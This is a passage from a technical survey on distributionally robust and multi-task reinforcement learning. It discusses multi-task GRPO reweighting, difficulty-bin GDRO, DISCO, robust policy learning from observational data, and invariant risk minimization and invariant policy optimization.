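With $\varepsilon = 0$ and a fixed policy, the adversary does best by putting all its weight on the weakest task. Ramesh and colleagues saw something close to this when they trained a model on the Countdown, Zebra and ARC puzzles. The weight jumped to whichever task was worst and stayed there until another task did worse. Countdown received almost no weight after the early steps, and both worst-task and average accuracy ended up low.

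AdamW, which updates the logits, probably contributed to this. It divides each gradient by its recent size, so a logit can move by roughly the learning rate of 0.025 at every step while its gradient keeps the same sign. After 100 such steps in opposite directions, two logits are 5 apart, and one task has about 150 times the weight of the other.

Their remedy takes into account how fast each task is improving. If $I_k$ is the change in the GRPO objective for task $k$ caused by the last policy update, the weight update replaces the return $R^k$ with

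$$s_k = I_k + \lambda R^k$$

For example, suppose one task has a return of 0.30 and has just improved by 0.05, while another has a return of 0.40 and has stalled. With $\lambda = 0.2$ the signals are 0.11 and 0.08, so the stalled task gains weight. With $\lambda = 1$ they are 0.35 and 0.40, so the task with the lower return gains weight instead. A large $\lambda$ brings the method close to strict worst-task training.

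The formula comes from a game at each step. The policy chooses an update direction to maximise a weighted sum of the tasks' improvements and returns, with a penalty on long steps, and the adversary chooses the weights. The best direction is the weighted sum of the tasks' gradients. The derivative of the game's value with respect to a task's weight is approximately $s_k$, up to a constant that $\lambda$ absorbs. This update no longer contains $\varepsilon$, so the algorithm does not exactly solve the problem with capped returns.

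### Restoring the intended proportions

A weight has little effect if most of a task's prompts produce no gradient. The ratio-preserving sampler therefore applies the weights to the prompts that remain after filtering:

1. It draws a target number of useful prompts for each task, according to the weights $z_k$.
2. It samples three times as many prompts as the batch needs. Tasks that recently lost a share $\rho_k$ of their prompts to filtering have their sampling weight multiplied by $\min(1/(1-\rho_k),\, 5)$.
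3. The policy answers the prompts, and the sampler discards those with zero gradient.
4. If a task is short of its target, the sampler draws more prompts, mainly from the tasks with the largest shortfalls, until it reaches the targets or a limit on the number of rounds.

Suppose two tasks have equal weights and lose 80 and 20 per cent of their prompts. Their multipliers are 5 and 1.25, so the sampler draws 80 per cent of the prompts from the first task. Each task then supplies 16 useful prompts for every 100 drawn in total. If the first task loses 95 per cent instead, the cap keeps its multiplier at 5 and it supplies only 4 useful prompts per 100, so the extra rounds have to make up the difference.

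In the three-task experiment, reweighting without this sampler gave ARC, the weaker task, an average weight of about 0.80, but ARC made up only about 0.45 of the useful batch. With filtering and resampling but no fixed proportions, its weight was 0.63 and its actual share was 0.36. With the full sampler, the weight and share were both 0.43, and ARC accuracy was 64.8 per cent instead of 62.4, despite the smaller weight.

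### Results for 3- and 7-billion-parameter models

The three-task experiment used puzzles of medium difficulty and 72 answers per prompt. These are the accuracies, in per cent, that Ramesh and colleagues report for Qwen-2.5-3B:

| Method | Worst task | Average |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 30.3 | 52.0 |
| GRPO with new weights only | 41.9 | 43.9 |
| DAPO | 52.6 | 65.2 |
| GRPO with the sampler and equal weights | 54.6 | 68.9 |

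The full method reached 58.8 per cent on the worst task with $\lambda = 0.25$, 28.5 points above GRPO. DAPO alone was 22.3 points above GRPO, so most of the improvement can be had from DAPO's filtering and clipping, without an adversary. Reweighting without the sampler made results more even across tasks but lowered the average by 8 points.

Resampling made each step of the full method take about 10 per cent longer than a DAPO step. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the full method still reached 50 per cent accuracy on the worst task in 38.6 hours, compared with 98 hours for DAPO. After 80 hours, average accuracy was similar, at 60.6 per cent for the full method and 59.4 per cent for DAPO, but worst-task accuracy was 53.6 per cent for the full method and 43.2 per cent for DAPO.

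The nine-task experiment, already compared with sequential training, had a worst-task accuracy of 46.3 per cent at $\lambda = 1.2$, the largest value tested. As $\lambda$ increased, worst-task accuracy rose and average accuracy fell. Larger values concentrated the gains on hard Zebra puzzles, the weakest task, while smaller values spread them across the hard tasks, with some loss of accuracy on the easy ones. The filter was more lenient than in the three-task experiment. A well-formatted wrong answer earned a reward of 0.1, so a prompt could count as useful when its answers differed only in format.

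A simpler remedy for collapse is a penalty that pulls the logits back towards zero. In the three-task experiment, a strong penalty matched the worst-task accuracy of the improvement-based update and had a higher average. With nine tasks, however, the same penalty left worst-task accuracy below DAPO's. A weaker penalty did better than DAPO but not as well as the improvement-based update.

The larger-scale test used Qwen2.5-7B and a more varied mixture of competition mathematics, ARC puzzles, and chemistry and physics questions. After 150 steps, accuracy on ARC, the weakest task, was 15.0 per cent with GRPO, 25.0 with DAPO, 33.1 with Multi-Task GRPO at $\lambda = 0.05$ and 37.6 at $\lambda = 0.2$. The larger $\lambda$ again lowered average accuracy. Multi-Task GRPO matched DAPO's final worst-task accuracy in 5.5 hours, while DAPO took 13.3. In another test, with OLMo-3-7B on four sciences,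 Multi-Task GRPO reached 45.8 per cent in the worst subject and beat all the baselines, several of which peaked and then declined.

The puzzle test sets contain 200 problems per task and difficulty level, so an accuracy near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 3.5 points. A 6-point lead over DAPO in any single experiment could be partly luck. The effect is probably real, though, because the gain is larger at 7 billion parameters and the results are consistently in the same direction.

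### Difficulty bins as groups

A dataset without domain labels may still contain prompts of very different difficulty. During training, Panaganti and colleagues estimate the model's pass@8 on each prompt, the chance that at least one of eight attempts is correct, and sort the prompts into ten bins. Prompts with an estimate below 0.1 go into bin 0, those from 0.1 to 0.2 into bin 1, and so on. A prompt changes bins only when its estimate has clearly crossed a boundary, so that random variation does not move it back and forth.

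Their first adversary, Prompt-GDRO, keeps a running average $S_b$ of the loss in each bin and multiplies the advantages of the bin's answers by

$$\omega_b = \min\big(e^{0.65\, S_b},\ 15\big)$$

after limiting $S_b$ to a fixed range. It uses the mean loss per prompt, because total loss would favour bins that merely contain many prompts. Weights of this form correspond to a softened version of the worst-group loss:

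$$\frac{1}{\eta}\log \sum_{b=1}^B e^{\eta L_b}$$

where $L_b$ is the loss in bin $b$. This exceeds the true worst loss by at most $\log B/\eta$. With ten bins and $\eta = 0.65$, that allowance is about 3.5, which is large for losses built from standardised advantages. In this setting, the softened objective may therefore be quite different from worst-group training.

The bins also make "worst group" an awkward target. Bin 0 contains only prompts with an estimated pass@8 below 0.1, so its success rate can never rise above that level. When the policy improves on a prompt, the prompt leaves the bin, so progress reduces the number of prompts in the low bins rather than raising the success rate within them. The method also doesn't ensure that the policy improves in every subject. If bin 0 contains hard questions in both law and mathematics, the policy can empty much of it by learning mathematics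 alone.

### Can the GRPO loss set the weights?

Panaganti and colleagues compute each bin's loss from the clipped GRPO objective plus a small KL penalty. Ramesh and colleagues argue that this kind of loss is a poor basis for setting task weights. The objective is zero whether a prompt's answers are all wrong or all right, so a task the model always fails can look the same as one it has mastered. Multi-Task GRPO therefore uses actual rewards for the $\lambda R^k$ term.

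The objection is correct, and it also applies to groups with mixed results, because the advantages in a rollout group always sum to zero. When the current policy is the one that generated the answers, the probability ratios are all 1, so the objective equals the mean advantage, which is zero however many answers are right. Its gradient can still be used to improve the policy. In the loss of Panaganti and colleagues, only the KL penalty remains, with a coefficient of 0.001.

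The value of the GRPO objective becomes informative once an update has changed the probability ratios. It is positive if the update made right answers more likely relative to wrong ones. Ramesh and colleagues use this value for the improvement term $I_k$. Solved tasks and tasks the policy never solves both have zero improvement, but the reward term distinguishes them.

The weights that Prompt-GDRO produced are further evidence that it does not target the worst bin. Early in training they favoured bins with a higher pass@8 than the average prompt, and later they favoured bins 6 to 8. If attempts are independent, a pass@8 between 0.6 and 0.9 corresponds to a success rate of only 11 to 25 per cent per attempt, so prompts in these bins are difficult but often produce both right and wrong answers. But in bin 0, at least 95 per cent of prompts would give zero gradient with the four answers per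 prompt used in training, and multiplying their advantage by 15 would not change that.

Prompt-GDRO thus seems to work as a curriculum that emphasises hard but learnable prompts. The loss printed in the paper does not explain this emphasis. It may come from an optional step that divides a bin's loss by its share of the batch, which amplifies rare bins, or from details of the code. Replacing the loss with the success rate, and changing nothing else, would show whether the choice of signal matters.

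### More answers for some bins

The second adversary, Rollout-GDRO, changes how many answers the model writes per prompt in each bin, rather than changing the weights. The number ranges from 2 to 12 and averages 4, so the total stays the same as in ordinary training. Panaganti and colleagues prove that if the gradient in bin $b$ has variance $v_b/n_b$ with $n_b$ answers, the total noise is lowest when $n_b$ is proportional to $\sqrt{v_b}$. For two equally common bins with $v = 1$ and $v = 9$, the best split is 2 and 6 answers, which gives an average variance of 1.0, compared with 1.25 for 4 answers each.

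The controller learns how many answers work well rather than applying this rule directly. It combines the GRPO loss with a penalty per answer, which it raises when the model exceeds its budget. Based on the training logs, the resulting allocation lowered the standard error of the training signal by an estimated 23 to 37 per cent relative to an equal allocation. Extra answers also make a zero gradient less likely. At a 5 per cent success rate, the chance that a group's answers are all correct or all wrong falls from 81 per cent with 4 answers to 54 per cent with 12.

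Panaganti and colleagues trained three Qwen3 base models on about 14,000 mathematics problems and tested the adversaries separately. These are the pass@8 scores, in per cent:

| Model | GRPO | Prompt-GDRO | Rollout-GDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 50.7 | 55.7 | 56.1 |
| 4 billion | 56.3 | 63.7 | 62.3 |
| 8 billion | 62.0 | 67.6 | 67.8 |

The gains are 5 to 7 points, which the paper reports as relative improvements of 9 to 13 per cent. The scores come from the best checkpoint of each run, which can inflate the results for every method, including the baseline. These scores show better overall performance but do not measure whether performance became more even. In a smaller study on the MATH dataset that did measure this, single-attempt accuracy in the worst group was 33.9 per cent with GRPO, 37.7 with a simpler form of GDRO and 39.6 with Prompt-GDRO.

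### Fixed weights for rare domains

If the main problem is that some domains are rare, a developer can correct for frequency without an adversary. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *DISCO Balances the Scales*, multiply each reward by two weights:

$$\tilde r_i = r_i \cdot \log\Big(1 + \frac{1}{p_d}\Big) \cdot \frac{1}{\bar r + \epsilon'}$$

Here $p_d$ is the share of prompts from domain $d$, $\bar r$ is the share of answers to the prompt that are correct, and $\epsilon'$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The advantage is the scaled reward minus its mean. DISCO does not divide by the standard deviation because that would cancel the weights.

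The logarithm only partly corrects for frequency. A domain with 75 per cent of the prompts gets a weight of 0.85, and one with 8.3 per cent gets 2.57. The common domain is nine times as large, so its total influence is still about three times that of the rare one. Weights of $1/p_d$ would make the totals equal, but they gave lower average accuracy for all three models Zhou and colleagues compared, by 2.4 points for a small Llama model and by less than half a point for two Qwen models.

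The second weight favours prompts with a low success rate, although Zhou and colleagues call $\bar r$ "self-consistency" and describe the weight as a focus on uncertain prompts. Without the domain weight, and ignoring $\epsilon'$, a right answer has an advantage of $1/\bar r - 1$ and a wrong one has −1. A right answer therefore gets +7 if it is the only one out of eight, but only +1 if four out of eight are right, which is where the outcome is most uncertain. Prompts with no right answers still have zero gradient.

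Each skewed mixture drew 75 per cent of its 4,000 training prompts from one of four kinds of task (sentiment classification, mathematics, factual questions and science questions). The imbalance did little harm to a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters trained with GRPO, which averaged 46.7 per cent with balanced data and 46.2 across the four skewed mixtures. DISCO averaged 47.8 on the same skewed mixtures, higher than GRPO with balanced data, so correcting the imbalance cannot be the only source of the gain. The difficulty weight or leaving out the division by the standard deviation probably contributed.

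DISCO's domain weights depend only on frequency, so they can favour a domain where the policy already performs well. In every mixture, accuracy was near 90 per cent on the sentiment task and below 17 per cent on factual questions. When both were rare, DISCO gave them the same weight, whereas an adversary that uses returns would give more weight to the factual questions.

### Robust policies from existing records

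Sometimes a developer has only records of past decisions and cannot collect new episodes. Mandal (2026), in *Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data*, studies one-step decisions, such as whether to offer someone job training. Each record contains a person's characteristics $X$, the treatment $W$ (1 or 0), the outcome $Y$ and a group. The average benefit of treatment for people with characteristics $x$ is $\tau(x)$. If $\pi(x)$ is 1 for treatment and 0 otherwise, the policy's value in group $g$ is

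$$A_g(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P_g}\big[(2\pi(x) - 1)\,\tau(x)\big]$$

The adversary may change the groups' proportions, but only within a chosen divergence $\rho$ of those in the data:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{p:\, D(p \| p_0) \le \rho}\ \sum_g p_g\, A_g(\pi)$$

With a KL divergence limit of $\rho = 0.1$, for example, the adversary can raise a group's share from 10 per cent to at most about 26 per cent. This limit suits a developer who expects a moderate change in the population, and it prevents the adversary from putting all the weight on one group.

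The records show each person's outcome under only one of the two choices, so the benefit $\tau$ has to be estimated. Mandal uses a doubly robust score:

$$\hat\Gamma = \hat m(X,1) - \hat m(X,0) + \frac{W - \hat e(X)}{\hat e(X)\,(1-\hat e(X))}\,\big(Y - \hat m(X,W)\big)$$

where $\hat m$ predicts the outcome and $\hat e$ the probability of treatment. Suppose the predicted chance of employment is 0.6 with training and 0.5 without, and half of such people receive training. A trained person who finds a job then has a score of 0.9, and one who does not has a score of −1.1. If the 0.6 is correct, these scores average 0.1, the predicted benefit. If the outcome model is wrong, the last term corrects the average, as long as the treatment probabilities are right.

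Mandal bounds how far the learned policy falls short of the best one. Part of the bound is a sum of terms $p_g/n_g^{\,c}$, where $p_g$ is the weight on group $g$, $n_g$ is its number of records, and $c$ depends on how quickly the two models improve with more data. If $c = 0.5$ and two groups have equal weight, the term for a group with 100 records is ten times as large as the term for one with 10,000. Giving a small group more weight adds no information about it, so collecting more data from it may be the most useful step.

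The guarantee assumes that there is no unmeasured confounder, such as the deleted domain label in the toy problem, and that treatment effects within each group stay the same. The published experiment does not test this group-based method. It uses simulated records modelled on a Californian job-training programme and allows changes in the whole distribution of people instead of group proportions. It also reverses the effect of education between the training and test counties, a kind of shift that the theory does not cover. One robust policy did clearly better than ordinary training in two of the test counties.

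### New domains and domains that cannot improve

A high worst-domain return protects the policy against any new mixture of the training domains, because a weighted average of returns can't be lower than the lowest one. It doesn't protect the policy in a new domain, where action S in the toy problem, for example, could earn nothing. Ramesh and colleagues note the same limit for Multi-Task GRPO, and leave open how well the method works when rewards can't be checked automatically. As with variance penalties, rewards must be on comparable scales across domains, because adding a constant to every reward in one domain can change which domain is worst.

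The method can also waste training on a domain that cannot improve. Suppose errors in the answer key limit domain A to an accuracy of 0.3, while domain B is at 0.6 and could reach 0.9. Improving B leaves the worst-domain return at 0.3, so the adversary keeps its weight on A. Allowing a gap of $\varepsilon = 0.1$ hardly helps, because B's return then counts only up to 0.4, which B already exceeds.

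Multi-Task GRPO may make this worse. A stalled task has a low return and no improvement, so both parts of $s_k$ increase its weight. The sampler then has to fill a larger quota for that task. If 98 per cent of the task's prompts have zero gradient, the model must answer about 50 prompts to find one that is useful, although the limit on sampling rounds bounds the extra computation.

*Heterogeneous Adversarial Play in Interactive Environments* (2025) trains an adversarial teacher to choose tasks for a student policy. It reports a related problem, that students learned poorly when the curriculum contained many tasks beyond their capacity. The method gives every task a minimum probability of being chosen, so that none disappears from training. In the example, a minimum of 10 per cent would let B continue to improve, but A could still be chosen the other 90 per cent of the time.

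Comparing each domain with a specialist's score, as suggested for variance penalties, would avoid this. The policy then minimises its largest shortfall:

$$\min_\pi\ \max_d\ \big(R^d_* - R^d(\pi)\big)$$

where $R^d_*$ is the return of a specialist trained only on domain $d$. Domain A then has a shortfall of zero and B has one of 0.3, so the weight moves to B. The result depends on the specialists being good. If a specialist fails because almost all its prompts have zero gradient, a domain that the policy could still learn will look finished.

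## Finding features on which one policy is optimal in every domain

A policy with a high worst-domain return in training can still fail in a new domain if it relies on features that predict reward only in the training domains. In the coloured-key task, for example, a robot trained with red and green keys may act wrongly when given a grey one. Some researchers therefore look for features on which a single action rule is optimal in every training domain, hoping that the rule will remain optimal in new domains.

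### How differences between domains expose shortcuts

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a classifier that must tell cows from camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so the classifier can do well in training by using the background. It then fails on a cow on a beach. The background is a shortcut, also called a spurious feature.

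A single dataset may not reveal the problem. But suppose 80 per cent of the cows photographed in one country stand on grass, compared with 90 per cent in another. Unlike the link between cows and their shape, the link between cows and grass differs between the two countries. Developers lose this information when they pool and shuffle the photographs.

A numerical example makes the cost of ignoring a shortcut clear. Let $X_1$ be a random number with variance $\sigma^2$. The outcome $Y$ is $X_1$ plus noise of the same variance, and $X_2$ is $Y$ plus noise of variance 1, so $X_1$ is a cause of $Y$ and $X_2$ is an effect. The best linear prediction from both is

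$$\hat Y = \frac{1}{\sigma^2+1}\,X_1 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+1}\,X_2$$

If $\sigma^2$ is 10 in one domain and 20 in another, the best weight on $X_2$ is 0.91 in the first and 0.95 in the second. For a model that uses only $X_1$, the best weight is 1 in both, but its mean squared errors are 10 and 20, while those of the rule above are below 1. Ordinary training therefore relies mostly on $X_2$, and its error can grow without limit if a new domain changes how $X_2$ arises. Worst-domain training has the same weakness because, as Arjovsky and colleagues show, its solution also fits some weighted average of the training domains, and the best fit to any such average relies mostly on $X_2$.

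A policy's own habits can also create shortcuts. *Breaking Habits* (2025) describes a robot that fetches coffee and makes copies. It can reach the coffee machine through a corridor or the printer room. If it always takes the corridor, it enters the printer room only to make copies, so being in that room predicts the task. A policy that relies on this correlation may start copying when a blocked corridor forces it to fetch coffee through the printer room. The paper argues that training with advantages reduces this problem. An action the policy almost always takes has an advantage near zero, so habitual actions have less influence on the features the network learns. The supporting experiments use three simple environments.

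### The invariance principle

Invariant risk minimization, or IRM, looks for a feature function $\Phi$ on which one classifier $w$ is the best available in every domain. If $L_d$ is the loss in domain $d$, the problem is

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_d L_d(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} L_d(\bar w \circ \Phi)\ \text{ for every } d$$

In the numerical example, a function that keeps only $X_1$ meets the condition, but one that keeps only $X_2$ does not, because the best weight on $X_2$ alone is 0.952 in the first domain and 0.976 in the second.

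The problem is hard to solve because every constraint contains another optimisation. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore use a penalty, in a version called IRMv1:

$$\min_\Phi\ \sum_d \left[ L_d(\Phi) + \lambda \left( \frac{\partial L_d(w \cdot \Phi)}{\partial w}\bigg|_{w=1} \right)^{\!2}\, \right]$$

Here $\Phi$ is the whole predictor. The penalty is positive if multiplying all of $\Phi$'s outputs by a number slightly above or below 1 would reduce the loss in some domain. For the rule $0.952\,X_2$, the squared derivative is zero in the first domain and about 3.3 in the second. Only two linear rules have no penalty in either domain. One predicts $X_1$, and the other always predicts zero, which is invariant but useless.

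Sonar and colleagues apply the same principle to policies by replacing losses with returns. They maximise the total return, $\sum_d R^d(\pi \circ \Phi)$, subject to shared optimality, meaning $\pi$ must be the best rule for $\Phi$ in every training domain. Maximising the sum favours features that allow a high return.

### The causal assumption

The hope that such features will work in new domains rests on a causal model, in which each variable follows a rule that depends on its direct causes and some noise. A new domain replaces some of these rules, but as long as the rule for $Y$ stays the same, so does the probability of $Y$ given its direct causes. For policies, Sonar and colleagues require that differences between domains leave the optimal actions unchanged. A difference in key colour meets this requirement. But if red keys opened the left door and green keys the right one, the optimal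 action would depend on colour, and the policy should use it.

*Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) restates the case for invariance as a better guide to truth than probability. Lopez-Paz, who helped develop IRM, defines invariance with respect to "relevant transformations of the environment". The data alone do not determine which transformations are relevant, so somebody must decide.

Even with suitable domains, invariance alone does not identify the direct causes of the outcome $Y$. Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, proves that, under certain conditions, a set of variables is invariant exactly when it contains all the direct causes of $Y$ and nothing that $Y$ affects, directly or indirectly. The direct causes are therefore the smallest invariant set, but a larger invariant set can also include irrelevant variables. Sonar and colleagues' description of the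 direct causes as the only set with a stable relation to the outcome is therefore too strong.

Patel's conditions require the domains to vary enough that every set that omits a direct cause of $Y$ or includes an effect of $Y$ has a different relation to $Y$ in at least two domains. Invariance is also difficult to test with limited data. Two natural statistical tests, designed to reject a truly invariant set 5 per cent of the time, rejected it 49 and 100 per cent of the time.

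*Invariant Policy Learning* (Saengkyongam, Thams and colleagues, 2021) argues that, for one-step decisions, invariance matters only when some relevant variables are hidden. If none are hidden, domains with the same reward mechanism already share a best unrestricted policy. If some are, the policy may rely on an observed variable whose relation to the hidden ones changes between domains. The paper proves that, in this case, an optimal invariant policy generalises under suitable assumptions.

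*Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization* (2023) relaxes the requirement so that only the difference between the effects of actions has to stay the same. Suppose a treatment raises recovery from 50 to 60 per cent in one hospital and from 70 to 80 per cent in another. The treatment adds 10 points in both, so the same policy is best in both. In a partly simulated study of mobile health interventions, a policy based on features with this property did better in new environments than one that used all the available information.

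### Invariant Policy Optimization as a game

Sonar and colleagues' algorithm, Invariant Policy Optimization or IPO, adapts a game that Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*, designed for classifiers. Each training domain is a player. With $n$ domains, IPO works as follows:

1. Each domain $d$ gets its own policy $\pi^d$. The agent acts with the average, $\pi^{\mathrm{av}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_d \pi^d$.
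2. The first domain's player runs the average policy in its own domain. It uses PPO to change only $\pi^1$, so that the average earns more there.
3. The other players take their turns in the same way.
4. In one version of the algorithm, PPO also updates the shared features $\Phi$ to raise the total return across domains.
5. The rounds continue, and the final policy is the average.

The game is at a Nash equilibrium when no player can raise the average policy's return in its own domain by changing its own policy. Suppose there are two domains, A and B, and some policy $\pi^*$ would do better in A than the current average. Player A can switch to $2\pi^* - \pi^B$, which makes the average equal to $\pi^*$. At an equilibrium no such improvement exists, so the average must be optimal in A, and by the same argument in B. Conversely, if the average is optimal in both domains, neither player can gain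 by changing its own policy, so equilibria correspond to invariant policies.

This proof requires that adding two allowed policies, or multiplying one by any number, gives another allowed policy. Probabilities don't meet this condition, because $2\pi^* - \pi^B$ can be negative. With a fixed list of actions, IPO averages the networks' scores for each action, which can be any number, and then converts the averages into probabilities. With continuous actions, it averages means and standard deviations, which must stay positive. If B's policy has a standard deviation of 1, A cannot bring the average below 0.5, so the proof does not fully cover continuous actions.

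The theorem also does not guarantee that training reaches an equilibrium. Ahuja and colleagues point out that no known method is certain to find one in games of this kind.

### Why the features may stay unchanged

In most of the experiments, Sonar and colleagues set $\Phi$ to the identity, so the policies receive the raw observations. The policy network can itself do anything a separate feature function could, such as discarding colour. They found no significant benefit from updating $\Phi$.

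This shows that a colour-blind policy is available, but the equilibrium condition does not select it. In the coloured-key task, any policy that acts optimally with red and green keys is an equilibrium, whatever it does with grey ones. Ahuja and colleagues prove that the identity feature function is sufficient, but only in comparison with invertible feature functions, which cannot discard colour.

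The coloured digits described earlier pose the opposite problem. Colour improves predictions in both training domains, but more in one than in the other. If the classifiers can use colour freely, no equilibrium exists, not even one that ignores colour, because the two domains have different best classifiers. In a similar task with pictures of clothing, training accuracy oscillated between about 88 per cent, when the model relied on colour, and 75 per cent, when it mostly did not. Ahuja and colleagues waited for stable oscillations and then stopped training when accuracy fell below a threshold chosen from the accuracy plot, which works only if someone knows that the less accurate model is better.

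With this rule, the game with unchanged features reached a test accuracy of 59.9 ± 2.7 per cent on the coloured digits, compared with 62.8 ± 9.6 per cent for IRM and 10.5 per cent for ordinary training. Across four datasets, the game's average accuracy was clearly higher than IRM's only on the clothing pictures, but its results varied less between runs on all four.

The way IPO takes its steps may matter more than the equilibrium. For a linear policy with parameters $K^d$ and raw observations, one round of small gradient steps of size $\eta$ changes the average by approximately

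$$\Delta K^{\mathrm{av}} = \frac{\eta}{n^2}\sum_d \nabla R^d(K^{\mathrm{av}})$$

which is pooled training with a smaller step. But Sonar and colleagues used Adam, an optimiser that divides each gradient by its recent size, and each player's gradients come from a single domain. If one parameter's gradient is steadily 0.3 in A and −0.1 in B, pooled training keeps raising the parameter. In the game, Adam turns the two gradients into steps of roughly equal size in opposite directions, and these cancel. Parameters on which the domains disagree therefore change less. The experiments do not separate this effect from the invariance principle.

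### Three tests of Invariant Policy Optimization

The first experiment is a linear control problem with 20 state variables. The observation contains the full state, encoded the same way in every domain, plus many distractor values that depend on the state differently in each domain. A policy can learn during training to infer the state from the distractors, but this fails in a new domain. The table shows the cost in a new domain after training on five domains. Lower is better, and an oracle that observes the true state has a cost of 32.1.

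| Distractor dimensions | Gradient descent | Overparameterized policy | IPO, raw observations | IPO, learned features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 46.3 | 36.3 | 42.5 | 38.5 |
| 500 | 70.3 | 54.3 | 50.8 | 48.0 |
| 1,000 | 78.6 | 64.5 | 52.3 | 53.9 |
| 2,000 | 94.7 | 79.1 | 59.4 | 62.0 |

The overparameterized policy is also linear, but multiplies two matrices instead of using one. Training then tends to find policies that depend less on the distractors. The overparameterized policy beat both versions of IPO with 100 distractor dimensions, but IPO did better with 1,000 or more, by several times the standard deviation over ten runs. With 1,000 distractor dimensions and raw observations, increasing the number of domains from two to ten also lowered IPO's cost from 78.8 to 43.2.

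Requiring one policy to be optimal in every domain cannot by itself explain these gains. With 1,000 distractor dimensions, the policy has 1,020 weights for each action variable, and optimal behaviour in five domains with 20 state variables fixes only 100 combinations of those weights. Many policies that rely on distractors are therefore optimal in all five domains, so the improvement must depend on which optimal policy training finds.

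In the coloured-key experiment, the robot trained in 48 small grid worlds, half with red keys and half with green. Both methods earned an average reward of 0.94 with these colours. With grey keys, IPO earned 0.85 ± 0.03 and PPO 0.80 ± 0.12 over ten runs. The 0.05 difference in averages has a standard error of about 0.04, so it could easily be chance. The difference in variation is more convincing, although a few bad PPO runs could produce it. The simulator encodes red as 0, green as 1 and grey as 5, so the test measures both whether a network ignores colour and how it handles an unusually large input.

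The third experiment used a simulated robot that opens doors with a hook. It trained with hinge friction of 0 and 0.1, then faced much stiffer doors. These are the success rates over five runs, in per cent:

| Friction | PPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 96.6 ± 2.1 | 99.0 ± 1.3 |
| 1.3 | 89.8 ± 8.1 | 93.8 ± 5.9 |
| 1.5 | 78.2 ± 13.7 | 81.0 ± 12.6 |

The gap at the highest friction is far too small to distinguish from chance, but the robots' behaviour is more informative. IPO learned to pull the door with the inside of the hook in all five runs. PPO learned this in one run, used the outside of the hook in three, and mixed the two in the last. The outside of the hook works at low friction but less reliably on stiff doors. IPO used half of PPO's learning rate in both the key and door experiments, which may also have affected how stable the results were.

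### Causes of return in block MDPs

*Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (Zhang, Lyle and colleagues, 2020) studies domains that differ only in their observations. In a block MDP, all domains share the same hidden states, dynamics and rewards, and each observation can come from only one hidden state. The camera position or wall colour may differ between domains, for example, but the same image can't represent two different states.

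A policy needs features that predict later rewards as well as the immediate one. In CartPole, where a cart balances a pole, the cart's position and the pole's angle determine the immediate reward, but predicting later rewards also requires their velocities. Zhang and colleagues prove that a sufficient set of features contains the variables that directly determine the reward and all the direct and indirect causes of those variables.

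Their method for linear problems finds this set with invariant causal prediction, a statistical procedure that looks for variables with a stable relation to a target. It applies the procedure first to the reward and then to each variable it finds. In a test with three variables and three training domains, it removed the irrelevant variable, and predictions remained accurate in new domains. But computation grows exponentially with the number of variables, so the method is unsuitable for images.

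For images, Zhang and colleagues train two kinds of encoder. A shared encoder $\phi$ extracts the features relevant to the task, and a separate encoder for each domain extracts everything else. Training minimises

$$J = J_D + \alpha_R J_R - \alpha_C H(C(\phi))$$

where $J_D$ is the error in predicting the next observation from both sets of features, and $J_R$ is the error in predicting the reward from the shared ones. $C$ is a classifier that tries to identify the domain from the shared features, and $H$ is the uncertainty of its answer. The last term pushes the encoder to hide the domain. This is risky if the domains contain different mixtures of task-relevant states, because a feature can then reveal the domain and still be necessary.

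In one test, a simulated running robot appeared against two background colours in training and two others in testing. The method predicted the next observations better than a model trained on pooled data and better than IRM, which Zhang and colleagues found "very brittle to tune". Another test used a control policy trained on numerical inputs, including misleading copies of the state multiplied by 1 and 2 in training and by 3 in testing. The method had a smaller gap between training and test performance than pooled training or IRM. The image experiments measured errors in predicted observations and actions, not return, so they do not establish that a policy trained from images would achieve higher return in new domains.

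### Imitating an expert from several domains

Sometimes there is no reward signal, only recordings of an expert. *Invariant Causal Imitation Learning for Generalizable Policies* (Bica, Jarrett and van der Schaar, 2023) adapts the approach of Zhang and colleagues to this case. The method, ICIL, assumes that the expert's actions depend on features shared by all domains. It again separates these features from domain-specific ones, and adds a term that makes the two statistically independent. The policy learns to imitate the expert using the shared features. A further term penalises actions likely to lead to situations unlike those in the recordings.

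One test of ICIL was to predict from hospital records when clinicians put intensive-care patients on a ventilator. Bica and colleagues added artificial variables that matched the clinicians' decision 10 and 20 per cent of the time in the two training domains, but 80 per cent in the test domain. ICIL agreed with the clinicians in 85.5 per cent of cases, compared with 79.4 per cent for the best of four standard imitation methods. Adding the IRMv1 penalty to that method lowered its accuracy to 76.6 per cent, and adding it to the other three changed their accuracy by less than one percentage point. ICIL also earned higher returns than the alternatives in four simulated control tasks. The hospital test measured agreement with clinicians, not patients' health, and its artificial variables were much simpler than the shortcuts that real hospitals might produce.

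### Objections to invariant risk minimization

IRM's weak results in these experiments agree with theoretical criticism. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analyse a model in which some features always have the same relation to the label, while the relation of $d_e$ others varies between domains. When the observations are a linear function of these features, IRM generally needs more than $d_e$ training domains.

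An example with two domains and two varying features shows why. Suppose the label $y$ is 1 or −1, and each feature has a variance of 1. The features average $2y$ and $y$ in the first domain, and $y$ and $2y$ in the second. Each feature's relation to the label varies, but their sum averages $3y$ in both domains, so it satisfies IRM's condition. The sum also improves training predictions, so IRM's objective favors using it. In a new domain where the features average $-2y$ and $-y$, the sum points to the wrong label. In a third training domain where both features averaged $y$, the sum would have averaged $2y$ and failed the condition.

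For nonlinear models, having enough domains in this sense does not guarantee success. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses the stable features near the training data and all features everywhere else. When there are many varying features, this predictor differs from the ideal one on only a tiny fraction of training examples, so its IRMv1 penalty is almost zero. In a sufficiently different domain, it acts like an ordinary model, and if the shortcuts reverse there, almost all its predictions can be wrong. The same argument applies to several alternatives to IRM, including risk extrapolation. The theorem shows that the objective allows such a predictor, but it does not show that training would usually find it.

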